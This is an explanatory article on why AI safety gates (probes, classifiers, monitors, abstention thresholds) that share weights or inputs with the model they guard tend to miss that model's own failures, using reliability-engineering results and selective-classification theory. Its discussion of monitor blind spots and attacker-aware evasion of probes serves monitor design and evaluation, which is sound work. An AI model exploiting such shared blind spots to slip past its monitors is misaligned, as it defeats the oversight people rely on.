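# Correlated failure when a safety gate shares weights with the policy it guards

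## What is a safety gate, and how can it share weights with the model it guards?

A safety gate is a component that either lets an AI model's output through or stops it. A gate may hold back instructions for making a nerve agent, withhold a doubtful diagnosis, or block a command that would delete a database. The model it guards is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever maps a situation to an action. A gate may be called an abstention rule if it makes a model decline to answer, a classifier if it sorts text into classes such as harmful and harmless, a verifier if it checks an answer, or a monitor if it watches what an agent does. Each of these counts as a gate if its verdict determines what happens to the output.

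Engineers used this arrangement long before language models existed. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, describe systems in which a "primary" component does the computation and a checker looks for errors in the result. They explain that people tend to trust checkers because a checker only has to verify a result, so it can be simpler than the primary. Its specification also often has little in common with the primary's, so it seems unlikely to contain the same flaws. Many language model gates are less distinct from the policy they check, because their designers build them from the policy's own weights. If a flaw in those weights makes the policy fail, the same flaw may make the gate miss the failure.

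### Backbone, head and probe

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, the weights, come from training. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a new list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. The backbone is the part of the stack that turns an input into features that later layers use. A head is a small output layer that uses those features to produce one decision.

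*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) shows the two parts clearly, because its designers swapped one head for another. They took Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, discarded the head that predicts the next token, and attached a linear head that rates the safety of a response after every token. A linear head of this kind computes

s = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations for one token, w holds one learned weight for each number in h, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The gate stops the output when the score s exceeds a chosen threshold.

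A probe can apply the same formula to a model trained for another purpose. Its designers run labelled examples through the unchanged model, record the activations, and fit only the probe's weights. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on activations from a middle layer to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed probes that Google DeepMind now runs in production.

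### From full sharing to none

The gate and the policy can be the same network. In this setup, called self-verification, the designer prompts the model a second time, usually in a fresh context without the original conversation, and asks whether the answer is correct. *Verification Mirage* (2026) did this with medical questions about images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, including their own, without being told which model had written them. When a model judges its own answer, the gate and policy share every weight and differ only in their input text.

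A probe or head on the policy's frozen features shares all of the policy's layers up to the one it reads, and adds a few weights of its own. The Gemini probes are of this type. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. The first stage of that system is also a probe of this type. It is a linear probe on Sonnet's activations that scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier. *PGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to models that also take images, using features from several layers.

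A gate that shares somewhat less with the policy has its own last layers. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues copied the last layers of a Claude 3 model and retrained the copy to label prompts as harmful or not. The gate and the policy still shared the earlier layers. The smallest version retrained a single layer. They used a copy because retraining the policy itself could harm its other abilities and would make the gate harder to patch.

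A gate can be a separate model, fine-tuned from the same base as the policy, that repeats the whole calculation with its own weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task, so the two sets of weights start out identical and then diverge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes safety classifiers fine-tuned from the company's open gpt-oss models. The earlier *Llama Guard* (2023) was fine-tuned from Llama2-7b. How much such a gate has in common with the policy depends on the pairing. Llama Guard has a common ancestor with a Llama 2 chatbot, but not with another company's model.

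Models in one family can resemble each other even if they never shared weights, because one developer trains them on similar data. The second classifier in the Sonnet 4.5 system comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller member of the family. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used smaller Claude 3 models as gates in their experiments, and they note that those models had the same mix of training data as the large one.

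Product descriptions can make it hard to tell whether a gate has the same weights as the model it guards or is only a related model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends requests to leave its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, to "a separate agent" that runs GPT-5.4 Thinking. The two agents have separate roles and model calls, but they would have the same weights if the Codex session also ran GPT-5.4. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code also describes "a second model" that reviews actions. By default that model is Claude Sonnet 5, but if it is unavailable, the review usually falls back to whatever model the session is already using. A configuration setting can therefore change the gate from a related model to an identical one.

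An unrelated model comes from a different developer and training run. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini to flag harmful requests and compared these models with probes on other models' activations. Even unrelated models may have learned from some of the same public text.

Other gates are rules with no learned weights. Claude Code's deny rules block the tools that a user has listed, regardless of any model's output. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports tests of a simulated car in which a neural network drives and a separate monitor brakes when the car comes too close to an obstacle. The monitor measures distance by lidar, a laser sensor that the driving network does not use.

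The lidar matters as much as the missing weights, because a gate with separate weights can still fail with the policy if both receive the same misleading input. Designers can separate the inputs even when the weights are closely related. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of Claude Code's review in which the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive explanation could not sway the verdict. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) classifies gates by what they take from the policy. A "separated" gate uses nothing from the policy, a "dependent" gate uses the policy's output or confidence, and an "integrated" gate and its policy are one model with an extra output that means "no answer". Haiku reading Sonnet's replies is a dependent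 gate, although it runs on its own weights.

### Why designers share

Gates share weights with the policy mainly to reduce the cost of running them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the model. For a linear probe, they assume about 0.1% of the policy's compute, which is an illustrative figure because the true architecture is confidential. The probe needs so little compute because the policy has already computed the activations, and the probe adds little more than one multiplication per activation value.

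A probe can also reduce delay when the gate checks replies. It can score a reply while the policy is still producing it, whereas a standalone classifier needs at least one pass of its own before it can return a score. The probe loses this advantage for incoming prompts, because a small classifier can run in parallel with the policy.

Designers also share weights to reuse the features a large policy model has learned, which come from far more training than anyone would give a gate. In the Claude 3 experiments, a copy of the policy with one retrained layer did about as well as a separate model that took a quarter as much compute to run as the policy.

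Probes also have drawbacks. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that a probe works only with the model whose activations it reads, cannot screen a request before that model starts processing it, and is unavailable to customers who access a closed model over the internet. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a probe might be less robust than a separate classifier against attackers who know about the probe, partly because it is integrated into the model under attack. The attackers in their study did not know about the probes.

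### Counting joint failures

Joint failure happens when the policy fails on an input and the gate lets the failure through. Take an invented example of 10,000 inputs, on 200 of which the policy fails:

| | Gate passes the output | Gate stops the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fails | 64 | 136 | 200 |
| Policy's output is fine | 9,702 | 98 | 9,800 |
| Total | 9,766 | 234 | 10,000 |

The gate stops 136 of the 200 failures, a catch rate of 68%. The other 64, or 0.64% of all inputs, are joint failures. Each is a false acceptance by the gate, meaning that it passes an output it should stop. The gate also stops 98 good outputs. These false alarms are 1% of the good outputs but 42% of everything it stops.

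The names for these quantities vary between papers. A false acceptance is a false negative if "dangerous" is the positive result, and a false positive if "correct" is. Safety engineers such as Popov and Strigini call the catch rate "coverage", but in research on abstention "coverage" means the share of inputs that the model answers (97.66% in the table).

The catch rate covers only the policy's own failures, while many published detection rates use a different denominator. Kramár and colleagues scored their probes against labels on the prompts, so an attack that Gemini would have refused counts as much as one it would have helped with. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues came closer to measuring joint failure. In their tests on recorded jailbreaks, an attack counted as successful only if the reply was harmful and the gate never raised a flag.

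Most gates produce a score, and setting the threshold to reduce false alarms makes the gate miss more dangerous actions. The tradeoff was steep in the early Claude Code classifier, which used a quick filter and then a slower second stage to recheck whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of actions in ordinary traffic and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. There were only 52 dangerous actions, all of them real failures of Anthropic's own agent that an employee or a later check had noticed.

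AUROC summarises a score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good output, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the gate in the table gave only two scores, "stop" and "pass", a random failure would outrank a random good output 67.3% of the time (0.68 × 0.99) and tie with it 32.4% of the time, so the AUROC would be 0.835. AUROC is less useful for safety work because it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would deploy, since they cause too many false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used a variant restricted to false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

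### Two questions about correlation

A gate may tend to miss its own policy's failures in particular. Suppose the gate in the table catches 90% of comparable mistakes made by other models but only 68% of those made by its own policy. The gap is a sign of gate-policy correlation, and it means that a miss rate measured on other models' errors can understate joint failure. Popov and Strigini call this kind of system asymmetric because its two parts, here the gate and the policy, do different jobs.

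The other question, gate-gate correlation, is whether two gates miss the same cases. A second gate that also catches 68% of the policy's failures contributes nothing if it misses the same 64 as the first. If its misses are independent of the first gate's, it lets through about 20 of the 64, and joint failure drops from 0.64% to about 0.2%. Two such gates form what Popov and Strigini call a symmetric system, in which several components perform equivalent functions.

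An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured the overlap between two gates, human testers and an automatic classifier. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused 143 of the commands and the classifier blocked 937. Both stopped 137, the classifier alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped 6, and neither stopped 110. If the two had missed commands independently, about 100 would have passed both. The experiment does not measure gate-policy correlation, because the dangerous commands were planted rather than produced by the agent's own mistakes.

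Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the scores of a probe on the policy's activations and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers. A probe can therefore be useful alongside another gate and still share blind spots with the policy it reads.

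## Why do two components fail together more often than their separate error rates suggest?

A policy and its gate usually fail together more often than their separate error rates suggest, because some inputs are hard for both. A blurred scan, for example, can lead a policy to the wrong diagnosis and also hide the mistake from the gate. If the policy fails on 2% of inputs and the gate would miss a failure on 5% of inputs, multiplying the rates gives joint failure on 0.1% of inputs. The actual rate is higher if the gate is worse on the inputs where the policy fails than on other inputs.

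Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, a technique from the late 1970s. Separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Advocates of the technique hoped that the versions would fail independently, so that one version's failure on an input would not make another's more likely. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why versions can fail together even if the teams never communicate.

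### Uneven difficulty

Their argument carries over to a policy and a gate. Let p(x) be the chance that the policy fails on input x, and m(x) the chance that the gate would accept that failure. Assume that the two are independent once the input is fixed, so that the chance of joint failure on x is p(x) × m(x). A deployed system receives many different inputs, so its overall rate of joint failure is the average of this product, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. If E stands for that average, then

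joint failure = E[p × m] = E[p] × E[m] + Cov(p, m)

The last step follows from the definition of covariance. Cov(p, m) is positive if the gate tends to be weak where the policy is weak, and negative if the gate tends to be strong there. Multiplying the two error rates gives only the first term and omits the covariance.

An invented example shows how large the covariance can be:

| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Policy fails (p) | Gate would accept the failure (m) | Joint failure (p × m) |
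|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.005% |
| Hard | 10% | 15.5% | 41% | 6.355% |
| Weighted average | | 2% | 5% | 0.64% |

The policy's average error rate is still 2% and the gate's is still 5%, but they fail together on 0.64% of inputs, compared with the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. The difference of 0.54 percentage points is the covariance between their error rates across easy and hard inputs. In 10,000 inputs, the policy fails on 45 easy ones and 155 hard ones. The gate accepts fewer than one of the 45 and about 64 of the 155, so it passes 32% of the policy's failures.

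Testing can overstate how many failures the gate will catch in use. Suppose developers plant failures evenly across all inputs and the gate misses 5% of them. They might expect it to catch 95% of failures in use, but it would catch only 68%, because more than three quarters of real failures come from the 10% of inputs that are hard, and the gate misses more failures on those inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee studied the case in which both components do the same job. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those that a population of programmers might write. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on input x. Two programs drawn separately have the same θ, so the covariance becomes a variance:

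chance that both fail = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance in difficulty is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so programs written independently fail independently only in that unlikely case. A low failure rate does not remove the dependence, because it comes from the spread of difficulty and not the average. In one of their illustrations, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, any other input causes at most a tenth of the programs to fail, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. With this uneven difficulty, a majority vote needs seventeen programs to fail that rarely.

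These results are averages over programs that might have been written. A finished program usually behaves the same way each time it gets the same input, so its chance of failing on that input is 1 or 0. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, show that the covariance formula still holds for two finished programs, with ones and zeros in place of the chances. Developers can therefore estimate the covariance for a particular policy and gate by running both on the same realistic inputs, but they cannot calculate it from the two error rates alone.

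### Components that find different things hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs deliberately built by different methods, for example in different languages or with different testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the extra term is again a covariance, which can be negative. The formula for a policy and a gate has this general form because producing an answer and judging one are different tasks.

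Suppose the designers in the example train a new gate mainly on hard inputs, so that it would accept 5.5% of failures on easy inputs and only 0.5% on hard ones. Its average error rate is still 5%, but the joint failure rate falls to about 0.03%, a third of what it would be if the gate and policy failed independently. The new gate passes fewer than 2% of the policy's real failures, compared with 32% for the old one.

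A negative correlation is possible, but designers cannot assume it. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs. It was positive in one set and negative in the other, which came from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. They conclude that nobody could yet justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

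Using a gate that tends to fail on different inputs from the policy does not always lower the joint failure rate, because that gate may also be much less reliable. A gate that accepts 35% of failures on every input has no covariance with the policy, yet its joint failure rate would be 0.7%, slightly worse than the original gate's.

Covariance can also change as developers improve a system. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes individual versions more reliable but may make them less diverse. In their driving simulation, Terrosi and colleagues examined a similar concern about retraining a policy.

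### Separating shared weights from shared difficulty

The policy and gate in the table could be unrelated models, with no weights in common, that both fail more often on the same tenth of the inputs. A correlation between their failures therefore does not show that shared weights caused it.

Shared weights could add a further effect. On one and the same input, the flaw that makes a particular policy fail may also make the gate built from it accept the failure. To describe this, let p(x) and m(x) now be averages over many training runs that follow the same recipe but start from different random weights. Let c(x) be the covariance that remains on input x when the policy and gate come from the same run. Then

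joint failure = E[p] × E[m] + Cov(p, m) + E[c]

Cov(p, m) is the effect of shared difficulty, and E[c] is the effect of building both components from the same run.

A comparison with a twin model would isolate E[c]. The developers train the policy twice on the same data, from different random starting weights, build a gate from each copy by the same method, and test both gates on one copy's failures. Both gates see the same inputs and wrong answers and have the same training data, and neither should be better on average, so a consistent difference must come from the shared weights. If joint failure were 0.80% with the policy's own gate and 0.64% with the twin's, sharing would account for 0.16 percentage points. The developers would need several pairs of runs, since one gate may be better by luck.

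The difference could also favour sharing weights. The policy's activations may contain traces of how it reached an answer, and these could help its own gate recognise a mistake. E[c] would then be negative.

Training a large model twice is expensive, so researchers may have to compare two existing models, A and B, by testing each model's gate on both models' failures. Suppose that A's gate misses 32% of A's failures and 20% of B's, while B's gate misses 22% of A's and 30% of B's. Each gate does worse than the other on its own model's failures, a pattern that neither a weak gate nor subtler mistakes by one model would produce. But A and B probably differ in their training data as well as their weights, so researchers cannot tell from this comparison which is responsible.

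Testing only one model's gate and adjusting for difficulty is a weaker test. Researchers might sort inputs into easy and hard classes and look for correlation within each class. But any remaining variation in difficulty within a class would still produce a correlation, which they could easily mistake for an effect of shared weights.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it. The program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

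Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests differed for each program because a common set might have filtered out bugs that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of these, eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on roughly 130 inputs. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance could not explain it.

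Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not true when the computer rounds numbers. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did.

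Shared teaching does not seem to explain the common faults, because they involved programs from both universities. In a questionnaire, the programmers also gave similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. Both findings fit Eckhardt and Lee's account. Knight and Leveson mention another possibility, that compilers and tests remove unusual bugs and leave behind the misconceptions that many people share.

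#### The dispute

The criticism came mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the problem was small, that the students had not followed a rigorous development process, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited a UCLA project with six programs in six languages, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

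Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA project had counted identical faults and had not tested whether the programs failed independently. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and in Knight and Leveson's own experiment some of these faults were in unrelated parts of the code. They also noted that the UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. In a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs and a method close to UCLA's, researchers also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

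The reply is convincing on the statistics, because no one can establish that failures are independent by counting identical faults. The critics may still be right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, but neither side had a controlled comparison of development methods. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied.

Majority voting still reduced failures in their results. A single program failed on average on 0.07% of inputs, while a system of three programs with a majority vote failed on about 0.004%, roughly seventeen times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the three-program system would have failed on about one input in a million, more than 600 times less often than a single program. Reliability also varied a lot around these averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some of the three-program systems were less reliable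 than some single programs.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that components fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. Aviation regulators, for example, may require a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion flight hours, and joint failures that rare would almost never appear in a test.

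All 27 programs did the same job, so the experiment is closer to a test of several gates than of a policy and its gate. Littlewood and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a recovery block, in which an acceptance test checks the main program's result and switches to a second program if the result looks wrong. This prevented about 70% of the failures that the main program would have caused alone. The check or the second program could have been at fault in the remaining 30%, so the 70% figure does not measure the check alone.

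High costs long limited this kind of research, but *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models now write programs cheaply enough for people to try it again.

### Common causes and identical units

Risk analysts often summarise the dependence between similar units in a single number, the beta factor. It is the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause which also disables its partner, such as a flood, a maintenance error or a design fault. If each of two units fails with probability q, then

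chance that both fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers common causes and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, both units fail about once in 10,000 demands, compared with once in a million if they were independent. Almost all the risk comes from the first term, so adding more units of the same kind would help little if the common cause disabled them too.

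The beta factor suits interchangeable units better than a policy and a gate, which fail in different ways and at different rates. The nearest equivalent for a policy and a gate is the share of the policy's failures that the gate accepts, which is 32% in the example. Both numbers measure dependence without identifying its cause, so an estimate of β from observed failures may include the effect of uneven difficulty as well as common causes.

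The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, shows what can happen when β is close to 1. According to the inquiry board's report, the rocket had two units for measuring its motion, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The software, which came from Ariane 4, stored a value related to horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster, and the value became too large to fit. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed a fraction of a second later. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The standby unit could have protected the rocket against a random hardware fault, but not against a mistake in software that both units ran.

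Identical software does not always fail together, because the copies may receive slightly different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues describe fault-tolerant Tandem computers that ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software. The second copy kept the system running after 82% of software failures, since many occurred only in a particular state that the two machines were not in at the same time. In a separate experiment, researchers slightly changed inputs that had made programs from Knight and Leveson's study fail. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the bug.

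Self-verification also relies on changing only the input text. A fresh prompt may avoid an error that depends on the exact wording of the first one, but it is less likely to help if the model has learned a false fact.

### A complex channel and a simple one

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show how to avoid the covariance problem for some systems. Their starting example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Its main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it contains no faults. The backup channel is hard-wired and much simpler. Either channel can shut the reactor down, so the system fails in an emergency only if both channels fail.

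They call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail to maintain the critical safety properties, however long it operates. The backup might be perfect, but nobody can be certain. Let pA be the chance that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and pB the chance that the simple channel is not perfect. If the simple channel is perfect, the system cannot fail. If it is not, they assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex channel does. This gives

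joint failure ≤ pA × pB

The multiplication is valid here because pB is not an error rate that varies between inputs. In the earlier notation, m(x) is 0 for every input if the simple channel is perfect, and the worst-case assumption sets it to 1 for every input if the channel is imperfect. Since m is constant either way, it has no covariance with p.

Safety assessors do not know pA and pB exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If the complex channel fails a test, for example, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood a requirement that applies to both channels. Littlewood and Rushby account for such common causes with a separate probability, C, which makes the bound approximately C + pA × pB. With their illustrative values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB, the system fails on at most about 2 demands in 100,000, and half of that comes from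 C.

They extend the argument to a complex system with a simple monitor that can raise an alarm, which is close to a policy with a gate. They add a term for failures of anything the two share, such as sensors. An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows why that term matters. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on the aircraft. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands. A separate unit checked the fuel computers and had its own way of detecting low fuel, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless it judged that both computers had failed.

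A learned gate does not meet the conditions for this argument. Assessors can support a claim of perfection with a precise specification, a mathematical proof that the software satisfies it, and tests without failures. No complete specification exists for "harmful request" or "wrong diagnosis", and a neural network is far from simple. Littlewood and Rushby say that one failure in final testing invalidates the claim, and developers already know that learned gates such as the early Claude Code classifier make mistakes. For such a gate pB is 1, and the bound is no better than the policy's failure rate. The gate may still catch most failures, but developers can only find out how many by testing it on the policy's real failures.

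A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, relaxes the requirement slightly by considering a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose chance of failure is extremely small but not necessarily zero. A gate that misses several per cent of failures falls far short of this standard.

Anything that distorts the policy's activations could affect both the policy and a probe that reads them, so the term for common mechanisms might be large. A gate with separate weights avoids that link, but it is still a learned component whose mistakes depend on the input.

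Fixed rules come closer to a possibly perfect channel. Engineers could plausibly verify that Claude Code's deny rules always block the tools on a list. But the proof would cover only the listed tools, and an agent might do the same damage with another one. Littlewood and Rushby similarly point out that a monitor can check its rule perfectly even if the rule is a poor guide to danger. In 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

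## How does a model decide when to abstain, and what limits its judgement?

The simplest gate withholds an answer when the policy's confidence score for it is too low. This gate shares as much with its policy as any gate can, because the same weights produce both the answer and the score in a single calculation on the same input. Self-verification shares less, because the model checks its answer using a new prompt.

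### Chow's rule

Suppose that a model sorts inputs into classes. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c, a number between 0 and 1. Let p_k(x) be the posterior probability of class k, meaning the probability that k is the right class given the input x. Answering k has an expected cost of 1 − p_k(x), so the best answer is the class with the highest posterior, p_max(x). Abstaining costs c whatever the input. The model should therefore answer only if 1 − p_max(x) ≤ c, or equivalently

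p_max(x) ≥ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied abstention in a 1957 paper on character recognition. If a hospital considers a referral to a specialist one tenth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, then c = 0.1, and the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. No other rule based on the same information has a lower average loss, because Chow's rule picks the option with the lower expected loss for every input.

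The argument assumes that the posteriors are right, but a trained network only estimates them. Let q(x) be the network's own probability for its answer and r(x) the true probability that the answer is right. The rule picks the wrong option whenever q and r fall on opposite sides of 1 − c, and this raises the expected loss by the distance between r and 1 − c. Suppose c = 0.1 and the model assigns 97% probability to a diagnosis that has a 30% chance of being right. It will give the diagnosis, with an expected loss of 0.7, when abstaining would have limited the loss to 0.1. The same bad estimate leads the model to choose the wrong disease and the gate to accept that choice.

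In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) generated 1,000 points from one class and a single outlier from another. They then trained several classifiers with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one training example can affect the model. A classifier trained without privacy got the outlier right. All the private ones got it wrong, and those with stronger privacy were more confident in the wrong class. Stronger privacy therefore made the error harder to catch with a confidence threshold, even though the private classifiers were equally accurate.

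### The risk-coverage curve

Designers often cannot assign a value to c. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, mention an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where any value would be hard to justify. They therefore examine the whole tradeoff between answering more inputs and making fewer mistakes.

Let g(x) be 1 if the model answers input x and 0 if it abstains, and let e(x) be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. With E again standing for the average over inputs,

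coverage = E[g]

selective risk = E[e × g] / E[g]

Selective risk is the error rate on the inputs the model answers. It equals the joint failure rate, E[e × g], divided by coverage. The gate in the first section's table has 97.66% coverage and a 0.64% joint failure rate, so its selective risk is about 0.66%.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. In this invented example, a model answers ten inputs, and the gate accepts its answers in order of confidence:

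| Answers accepted | Confidence of the last one accepted | Is that answer right? | Selective risk | Selective risk with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | No | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Yes | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Yes | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | Yes | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.88 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.83 | Yes | 17% | 0% |
| 7 | 0.77 | Yes | 14% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.70 | Yes | 13% | 0% |
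| 9 | 0.61 | Yes | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.52 | No | 20% | 20% |

Two of the ten answers are wrong, including the most confident one. A gate that ranked both errors last could accept the other eight answers without a mistake. With this ranking, rejecting the least confident answer, which is the other error, lowers the error rate among accepted answers from 20% to 11%. Any stricter threshold raises the rate because it rejects correct answers while the confident error remains. Sampling the model again would not expose that error if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

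Even in a large test, where a single error hardly affects selective risk, a small group of confident errors can raise it substantially. If 1% of inputs are errors that the model ranks above all its other answers, selective risk is at least 5% at 20% coverage and at least 10% at 10% coverage.

### Softmax response and guaranteed risk

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

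p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax response uses the network's largest softmax output as the confidence score. A threshold depends only on how the score orders the inputs, so the score does not have to be an accurate probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared softmax response with a method that runs the network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, softmax response had an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, compared with more than 20% for the other method.

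They also devised a way to choose a threshold that keeps selective risk below a target with high probability. The designer supplies the trained classifier, m labelled examples, a target risk and a small permitted chance δ that the guarantee fails. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It sorts the examples by confidence and tries about log₂(m) thresholds by binary search.
2. At each threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted examples and calculates the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count. Each calculation uses an equal share of δ, so that the guarantee holds for all the thresholds together.
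3. If this upper bound is below the target, it tries a looser threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise it tries a stricter one.

With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.001, for instance, the algorithm tries 13 thresholds. To certify a 1% risk at one of them, it needs at least 943 accepted examples even if the model gets them all right, because (1 − 0.01)^943 is just below 0.001/13.

In the experiments, a network with a 6.5% error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, met a 1% error target by abstaining on 21% of the test images. Harder tasks required more abstention. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 network had to abstain on 74% of images to meet a 2% error target for its single best guess.

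This guarantee does not require the gate and the policy to fail independently. The labelled examples include the policy's real errors, even the confident ones, so the bound accounts for joint failure. If the score ranks inputs poorly, the designer loses coverage or finds that no threshold meets the target.

The guarantee requires the labelled examples and future inputs to come independently from the same distribution, so it no longer holds if a hospital buys a new type of scanner or attackers discover a new jailbreak. It also covers only the average over accepted inputs, so the error rate within a particular group of patients could be much higher than the target.

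### The gap to a perfect ordering

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), Rabanser and Papernot analyse why real gates fall short of a perfect ordering. A gate with a perfect ordering accepts all the right answers before any wrong one. If the model is right on a share a of all inputs, this gate's accuracy at coverage c is 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c is larger. The selective-classification gap at coverage c is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy on accepted inputs. In the ten-input example, the gap is 20 percentage points at 50% coverage and averages 27 points over the ten rows.

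They bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted inputs, because the input does not settle the answer. A blurred scan may fit two diseases equally well.
- Approximation error comes from a model that is too limited to match the best possible classifier.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It equals the model's accuracy on the share c of inputs where it is most likely to be right, minus its accuracy on the share c that the gate actually accepts.
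- Statistical noise comes from measuring on a finite test set. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n test examples.
- The remaining slack covers imperfect training and any shift between the training data and the inputs in use.

The terms overlap, so designers cannot use them to divide the gap into separate shares. If approximation error means the mistakes a model makes beyond those of the best possible classifier, then Bayes noise and approximation error on the accepted inputs add up to the whole selective risk. The paper's formula for approximation error does not quite match that description, and it would count some correct answers as errors. A gate that orders inputs badly may also accept more ambiguous ones, which increases both the Bayes noise term and the ranking error. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms can interact.

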